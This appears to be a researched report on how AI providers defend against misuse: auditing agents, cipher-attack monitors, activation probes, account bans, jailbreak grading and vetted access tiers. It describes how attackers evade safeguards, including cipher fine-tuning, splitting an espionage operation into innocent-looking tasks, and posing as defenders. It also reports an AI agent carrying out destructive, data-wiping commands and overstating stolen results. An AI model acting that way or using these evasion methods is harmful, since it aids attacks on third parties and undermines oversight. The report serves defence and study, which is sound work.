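Safety tests can also reject honest customers' models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model fine-tuned on data-analysis plans had failed the safety check, although a model trained earlier on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. Some inconsistency may be hard to avoid. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied whether safety measurements are repeatable, using 150 fine-tuned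 versions of two models, and concluded that fine-tuning lowers safety and makes evaluation results less consistent.

A more thorough approach is to have an AI agent investigate each job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent had six tools:

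- reading individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, so that a few bad examples couldn't hide among many good ones
- putting questions to both models and comparing the answers
- running a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- adapting that test to a suspected attack, for example by adding a secret phrase
- writing and running code, mainly to read and write coded messages

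The agent could use these in any order and finished by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tried it on eight malicious fine-tuned models, all of which had got past OpenAI's existing checks, and five legitimate ones. The legitimate models included one trained on Kashmiri text and one trained on insecure code for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the percentage of malicious-model audits that flagged the model, depending on how many false alarms the provider accepts.

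| Tools available | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten audits and a reviewing agent, with training data and both models | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

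The standard test does poorly by itself, which is a problem for providers that depend on one. Much of the improvement comes from letting the agent use the training data to decide what to test for. In one audit, the agent worked out a code from a few training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. Only the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

Giving the agent more tools also made it better at finding real weaknesses in the legitimate models, which the researchers counted as false alarms. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless customer's model. The underlying problem is that ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. A provider might reasonably block such a model but would be wrong to ban the customer.

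The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because they come from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five legitimate models. A rate of 1% therefore means a single false alarm. Even if that rate is right, a busy service could get many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs and ten are malicious. The agent would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. That seems manageable if a person reviews the flagged jobs, but not if the provider rejects them automatically.

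Egler and colleagues say that their agent isn't ready for production because attackers could still often get past it. But it has plenty of room for improvement, since the audits lasted only about 20 turns and the agent couldn't look at the models' internal states. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 partly because a stronger model, Opus 4, had safeguards that made it refuse to handle some weapons content and coded messages. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better, although attackers can use newer models too.

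### Monitoring the tuned model in use

If a malicious model gets through all of this, the provider still handles the requests sent to it and the answers it gives. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies a particularly difficult case, in which a customer fine-tunes the model to understand a code and then makes harmful requests in that code. A human reviewer or an ordinary filter may see nothing wrong with the conversation.

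The researchers built a benchmark called CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness) to compare ways of catching this. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for legitimate uses, such as chat and protein research, and for harmful conversations in seven codes. They left three of the codes, including one from a different family, out of their own monitor's training data to test whether it could recognise codes it had not been trained on.

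OpenAI's moderation filter caught at most 0.2% of the harmful requests in any code. A separate Claude model, told to watch for coded messages, caught all of them in five codes, but only 80.7% in another and 45.8% in the last. When asked to check its own inputs, the fine-tuned model did better, catching at least 87.4% in every code. But a provider can't trust this method much, because the attacker trained the model that does the checking.

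The best monitor was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states instead of its text. It caught between 96.8% and 100% of harmful requests in every code, including 99.5% in the one from the unfamiliar family, and was at least 99.6% accurate on the models with legitimate uses. The probe probably works because a model has to work out what a coded request means before it can answer, so the meaning shows up in its internal states even when the text looks innocent. It also needs very little computing, which matters for a check that has to run on every request.

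When trained only on plain text, the probe was poor at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar codes. Adding training examples from one family of codes improved it greatly, and each further family helped a bit more.

These results are impressive, but Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it. They found about 100 independent patterns in the model's internal states, each of which was enough to identify harmful requests, so a given probe might miss harm that appears in a different pattern. They also left out two codes that are more secure because the model couldn't learn to use them, but a more capable model might.

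The probe is still the most promising of these defences to fund, mainly because it is cheap and did so well on unfamiliar codes. The provider also controls it, so an attacker who only has an account can't inspect it, switch it off or test evasions in private. Each failed attempt gives the provider another reason to look at the account.

### Withdrawing the service

A provider can avoid the problem by ending its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is about to do. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that hadn't used it before. On July 2, it shut out those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, though some customers may be able to arrange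 dedicated capacity for longer.

OpenAI has attributed this to falling demand. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and prompting is now cheaper and faster. The quoted passages don't mention safety, so the decision is poor evidence that OpenAI thought the service too dangerous to run.

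Nevertheless, closing the service blocks this route of abuse on OpenAI's platform more reliably than any of the defences above. But it harms customers who still need fine-tuning. One of them wrote in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that the change hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who thinks most developers have moved on to better prompts and tools while a small elite trains models more than ever. Customers who want to keep fine-tuning can use open-weight models, but then no provider checks their data or monitors how they use the result.

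Other large providers have kept their fine-tuning services. Google's customers can still fine-tune Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. StreamingMeme's summary of Google's documentation, *Google Cloud opens supervised fine tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro*, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In May 2026, Sawers reported that companies could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform. In 2025, Microsoft let Azure customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.

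Few of these are their developers' best models. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only the GPT-4.1 family, although the company is directing customers to GPT-6 models as replacements for older ones. Google has been slow to offer fine-tuning for its newer models. In spring 2026, a customer complained in a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, that Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't yet allow fine-tuning of any Gemini 3 model.

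Customers mostly can't fine-tune a provider's strongest models at present, which weakens the claim that guarding fine-tuning services protects those models. The case for investment is stronger for a company that wants to change this. If Google or Anthropic plans to let customers fine-tune its best models, it first needs audits and monitoring that work against determined attackers.

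## The case for monitoring use and closing abusive accounts

Customers mostly can't fine-tune the strongest closed models, so people who want to abuse one usually have to do it through an account. Supporters of monitoring think that most abuse of closed models happens this way, and that no amount of training will make a model refuse all of it. They want to invest in monitoring use after release, because a provider that notices an attack can stop it and learn from it.

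Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue for monitoring by comparing AI systems with ordinary software. No large program is free of defects, so companies employ teams that watch for break-ins and follow a set procedure when they find one. They think applications built on language models also need such teams, equipped with special tools because a failure often has no obvious symptom. They want operators to expect attacks and to record prompts, retrieved documents and the output of software tools, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Their paper is a position paper, so evidence on how well monitoring works has to come from elsewhere.

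Providers already do a lot of monitoring and close many accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. But the company bans people for any breach of its terms, including use from countries it doesn't serve, so the total is a poor measure of how many accounts were dangerous.

### One request, from refusal to ban

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of request a provider has to catch. In a simulated conversation, a user asks an AI agent to help shut down a company's billing system. The conversation starts harmlessly, but the user then tells the agent to overwrite the billing records so that nobody can recover them.

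The model's training should make it refuse, but the agent starts issuing the commands, probably because the user has presented the job as routine.

While the agent works, an automatic check that uses little compute scores the conversation. In this study, the check is an activation probe, the kind of small classifier that did well against coded requests to fine-tuned models. It flags both the user's instruction and the agent's response.

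The provider can then send the flagged conversation to a stronger classifier, usually a second language model that reads the text. Alfano and colleagues say that developers often combine the two because probes tend to be less accurate alone. The provider then runs the expensive check only on conversations the probe flags. But the second model can be wrong too. When the researchers gave this conversation to Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it flagged neither passage, so a provider that let it overrule the probe would have missed the attack.

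If the classifier agrees, the provider can block the answer and flag the account. A single flag is weak evidence of abuse, since an administrator might need to wipe a server, but a dozen in a week would be much more suspicious. Looking at the whole account can also expose someone who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. Anthropic has used software that summarises large numbers of conversations to find patterns of misuse.

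According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, human investigators then work out what the user was doing and how, and who the user is if the evidence allows. Some of their leads come from partner organisations or public sources. When they confirm abuse, Anthropic bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Finally, the provider can warn others. After banning accounts linked to a scam network that advertised jobs in Cambodia, OpenAI shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and tried to make it harder for the scammers to return. Such warnings are useful when no single provider can see a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), for example, cites a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's AI model.

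### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which it uses to predict what comes next. A simple probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b),  where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

h is the model's internal state at the current token, w is the probe's own list of weights, and w · h is the weighted sum. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The function σ converts the total into a probability p. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. Developers find w and b by training the probe on labelled examples. They also choose a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm whenever p exceeds it.

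A probe takes little compute because the model has to calculate h anyway. A text classifier has to process the conversation again with a second model, which may have billions of weights. If the provider wants the classifier's verdict before it shows the answer, the user has to wait.

Text classifiers are more flexible than probes, though. A provider can change what a classifier flags by rewriting its instructions, and can use the same classifier with several models. A probe works only with the model it was built for, and the provider must retrain it to change what it flags.

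Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI wanted a probe that could follow long sessions in which an agent uses software tools. The simple version scores each token using only the model's internal state at that token, so they built one that keeps a running summary. It compresses 5,120 numbers from one layer of the model into 64, uses these to update the summary, and computes a score from the summary. The probe has only about 350,000 weights.

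### Testing a probe for hacking

The researchers trained the probe for Beam, Reflection AI's own language model, using 52,387 conversations. About half came from deployment, and a third came from an automated attacker that tried to get AI agents to do harmful work. The rest came from outside suppliers. A language model divided the conversations into passages and labelled more than a million of them as harmful or harmless. It left passages unlabelled when it couldn't clearly classify them. The researchers excluded these passages from their tests, so the results leave out some of the hardest cases.

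They tested the probe on 6,282 other conversations, alongside three general-purpose language models acting as text classifiers. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most about 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate set. The table's last column comes from another test, on 3,217 harmless programming sessions. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmless programming sessions flagged |
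|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6 | 5.1 | 90.7 | 5.3 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0 | 3.5 | 85.8 | 4.8 | 0.09 |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at finding harmful passages but only slightly better at recognising harmful conversations. Its main advantage is therefore in showing where the harm occurs, which helps a provider interrupt an agent in the middle of a task but helps less in deciding whether to flag the account. But in 795 of the 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe raised its first alarm only after the first harmful passage.

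The comparison also somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers trained it for this job on similar data, whereas the text classifiers were general-purpose models that got one attempt at each passage. A classifier built to detect hacking might do considerably better. The text classifiers already did better than the probe on single requests outside a conversation when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

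A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the thresholds, but then it misses more abuse. When the researchers aimed to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations instead of 5%, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages, down from 93.1%. The 0.56% false-alarm rate on ordinary programming sessions is encouraging, but a busy service would still have many false alarms.

To measure the overhead, the researchers ran Beam on four GPUs, the specialised chips that AI models use, with 64 simultaneous users. They held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware, so sharing was cheaper in this test.

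Alfano and colleagues also wanted to know whether the probe could stop attacks that had already defeated Beam's other safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts its approach as it goes. Of its attempts, 8.27% succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones with the probe switched on and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. Only 0.56% of all attempts then still succeeded. (It's a coincidence that this matches the false-alarm rate on programming sessions.)

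This is a large improvement, but it probably overstates how well the probe would do against a determined attacker. Shade got no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't look for ways around the probe, whereas a real attacker would learn something from every blocked answer. Attackers can also keep trying. Shade tried to get Beam to do 88 different harmful things and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. With the probe, at least one successful attack still got through for 16.

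### Deciding which jailbreaks matter most

When a provider learns of a way past its safeguards, it has to decide how urgently to fix it. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft framework for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so that developers and governments could discuss the risks in the same terms. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

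Assessors score a jailbreak in four respects:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

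Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it makes the scale a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving. A jailbreak's rating can fall just because another company has released a model with the same ability. The scores also depend on judgement, and a company that grades its own failures has a reason to understate how serious they are.

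Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a platform where companies collect, and often pay for, reports of security flaws. Under the framework, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. Persuading people to report privately can therefore make a jailbreak less dangerous even before Anthropic fixes it.

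### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into computer networks. Two months later it disclosed the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

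The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also deceived Claude by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive testing.

People chose the targets. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The operators' role was mostly to approve each move to the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers had to check its results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work or presented public information as important discoveries.

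Claude's refusal training failed here, and a filter that judged each request separately would have had trouble for the same reason. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Speed alone would have been weak evidence of abuse, since plenty of legitimate software works that fast, but it is much more suspicious alongside repeated attempts to break into other people's systems.

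Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Monitoring worked in this case, but late. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had broken into several networks, and there were signs that it had handed its access to other teams. Banning someone from Claude doesn't remove them from a victim's network. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

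Some later attackers moved much faster. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days can't prevent this, so there is good reason to invest in automatic checks that can interrupt an attack in progress. Investigators are still needed to find the accounts those checks miss.

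### What providers have reported since

Anthropic's September report suggests that the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread. The company found them among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild it until they couldn't.

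Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may be working, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if it had failed to detect the attacks.

Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools, such as malware. This is more informative than a few striking cases, but it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. If Anthropic's detection tools are especially good at recognising malware, the figure will exaggerate how common malware is among abusers.

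OpenAI's recent reports concentrate on propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One wrote social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found had attracted little or no engagement.

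The Chinese case also shows how monitoring can uncover a group's plans, a benefit largely separate from blocking requests. One group asked ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that explained how the group planned to build credible accounts and avoid detection by social media companies. If ChatGPT had only refused to write the posts and nobody had looked further, OpenAI might never have learned about these plans.

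OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives further details. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America, and the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Chinese operation against American tariffs and technology policy had been Category 1.

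But a provider can detect an important operation without having contributed much to it. The Russians mainly used OpenAI's models to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI saw little use of them to create campaign material, so the ban may have done little more than slow their reporting. The reports are also doubtful evidence of the operation's success, since the operators had reason to impress their boss. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't verify the losses that members of the scam network in Cambodia mentioned in their chats.

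Google has a somewhat wider view because it also investigates break-ins for other organisations. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. The November 16 edition describes attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work autonomously. The May edition drew on activity in Gemini and on work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Because Mandiant starts from the victim, it can find attacks even when they used a model no provider was monitoring.

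That May, Google also announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker using an exploit it believes was AI-developed, which targeted a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. It's hard to confirm that an attack was prevented, and all three companies benefit from looking vigilant.

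These reports also tend not to cover what happens after a ban. Readers can't use them to measure displacement, because a provider usually can't see whether the people it banned have moved to a competitor or an open-weight model.

These reports also can't show what share of abuse a provider catches, because nobody knows how much it misses. Providers could estimate this share by paying testers to open ordinary accounts and attempt realistic misuse without warning the monitoring staff. They could then publish how many of the accounts they caught, how long it took, and how far the testers had got by then.

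## The case for limiting who gets access and how much they can use

Some requests look the same whoever sends them, so even a very good monitor can't separate the harmful ones from the legitimate ones. A company testing its own network and a criminal breaking into it may both ask a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic calls this high-risk dual use. In its view, the two cases differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and often neither is clear from the request. Supporters of access limits want providers to find out who a customer is before unlocking such abilities. They also want a cap on how much any account can try, because most customers will never go through a thorough check.

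OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. It favours know-your-customer checks like those used by banks, in which customers prove their identity. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

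Identity checks probably help mainly by giving would-be abusers more to lose, since knowing who someone is reveals fairly little about what they intend. The police can find someone who has shown a passport, and a ban is harder to evade when every new account requires a new identity.

### From Mythos Preview to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first organisations to get access. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received it. Participants could search their own and open-source programs for flaws and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks). Anthropic offered up to $100 million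 in usage credits, so they could do much of this work before paying for it.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. Neither announcement describes what the company logged.

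A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a newer model that share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers blocked potentially dangerous hacking requests, which covered writing exploits, penetration testing, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic expected to keep Fable's blocks until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

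This arrangement lets a company sell its best model for ordinary work without training a second one. It also depends heavily on the classifiers, because a jailbreak that broadly bypassed them would give the public much of what Mythos 5 gave its vetted users. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found such a jailbreak for Fable 5.

The current version of the programme dates from October 6, 2026, and has three tiers. All of them include Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

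| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations doing security work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
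| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised attack tests on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews new applications for this tier with the US government. Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. The programme relaxes only the safeguards against hacking, so the usual restrictions on biology still apply to vetted security teams.

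Anthropic also requires organisations to use multi-factor logins and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Defense Access will require logins that resist phishing and won't allow long-lived keys. The Red Team tier adds background checks and company-controlled devices. These strict rules are justified because a thief would get much more from a vetted account than from an ordinary one.

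The programme also limits how approved companies can pass access on. A security firm needs separate approval to use it for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, one vetted company could give access to any number of people Anthropic had never checked.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default. The verification programme also requires, by default, that people can review whatever the automated checks flag. Customers who are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal use.

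### OpenAI's models for vetted defenders

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could gain access by passing an automated identity check, while a limited set of organisations worked with the company on more permissive models. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also began offering vetted security companies, organisations and researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work. The model could examine compiled software for malware and weaknesses without the source code.

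OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differ. When a user asked for a program demonstrating a published flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the program. When the user then asked to test it on a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, and GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the test. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview.

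OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking. Someone without access to it who jailbroke GPT-5.5 might therefore get much the same help, so access tiers don't reduce the need for good safeguards on the public version.

OpenAI still forbids verified users to create or deploy malware, take data without permission, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. From June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models also had to switch on stronger account security. In its announcements, OpenAI is less exact about logging than Anthropic is. It mentions monitoring for misuse and warns that customers may not be able to combine these models with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of requests. This applies especially to customers on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI may not see who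 the user is or what the request is for.

The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants for identification and a description of their professional use. OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse, so it also relies on its other safeguards.

### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai tried a temporary version of the same idea in the summer of 2026. It had trained its GLM-5.3 model to find software flaws, and decided the model was capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments during that time, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. Accounts of the launch don't describe any logging or any published criteria comparable to the American ones.

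The delay may have restricted access less than it seems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as available at launch through Z.ai's public interface and subscriptions starting at $18 a month. If so, customers could already use the model under Z.ai's safeguards, and the delay only kept people from altering it or running it privately.

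Staged release, in which a developer opens a model to successive groups, works differently for open weights because nobody can take them back once they are released. The two weeks before release could still give partners a head start on repairing their software. They could also have revealed a reason to cancel the release, but that would have helped only if Z.ai was willing to cancel.

### The US order of June 2026

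Governments can also impose access limits. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

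The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that such a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product, and that applying this standard everywhere would stop nearly all new releases.

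The administration saw Anthropic's behaviour as part of the problem. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had damaged its trust. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government knew of something worse than the Amazon findings.

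On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, in which he said that exporting the models "no longer required" a licence. According to a Reuters account of the letter, cited by DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. By then, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms on routine programming.

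This episode lends some support to identity checks, because a company that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. But the order also shows how a check designed to keep out criminals could be used to exclude people by citizenship.

### What a cap on attempts does

Most customers won't belong to any vetted tier, and a provider has to assume that some of them are looking for a jailbreak. A cap makes this search more expensive. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting past the safeguards, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

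P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard stops 995 of every 1,000 attempts at misuse, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 5% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000.

Now suppose the provider closes an account after 10 attempts. Each account has about a 4.9% chance of producing a success, so an attacker who keeps opening new ones needs 1 ÷ 0.049, or about 20, on average. If an account costs c, the expected price of a successful attack is:

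cost = c / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows what happens to this price when accounts cost $50 each, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts before closure | Accounts needed on average | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 20 | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 40 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 2.5 | $130 |
| 5% | 10 | 2.5 | $125 |

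Better refusals and tighter caps reinforce each other. If a provider halves both the chance that each attempt works and the number of attempts each account allows, an attacker needs about four times as many accounts. How hard accounts are to get matters just as much. Opening 20 accounts is no obstacle when each is free and takes a minute, but it might be if each requires a different identity that passes a photo check. How cheaply an attacker could buy verified accounts depends on the market in stolen ones.

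About one attacker in 20 will succeed with the first account. Raising the average price of an attack is therefore not enough to prevent a very serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also quite generous to the provider, because real attackers learn from failures. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it or pass it on until the provider fixes the problem. The second success may need only one account, so a cap mainly makes a jailbreak harder to discover.

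In some cases, the assumption instead overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. If half of all harmful tasks have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible, the average is still 0.5%, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen task produce a success only about half the time.

A provider can also count only the attempts it detects. If it detects half of them and closes an account after 10 detections, the attacker gets about 20 attempts. Honest users will also cause some false alarms. A security researcher could easily trigger 10 in an afternoon on Fable 5, whose classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless. Slowing such an account down, or inviting its owner to apply for a vetted tier, seems more sensible than closing it.

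### Copying by mass querying

Usage caps work better against distillation than against any other abuse, because copying a model takes an enormous number of useful answers. Someone who wants a working exploit may need only one. Caps limit copying even when each request is harmless.

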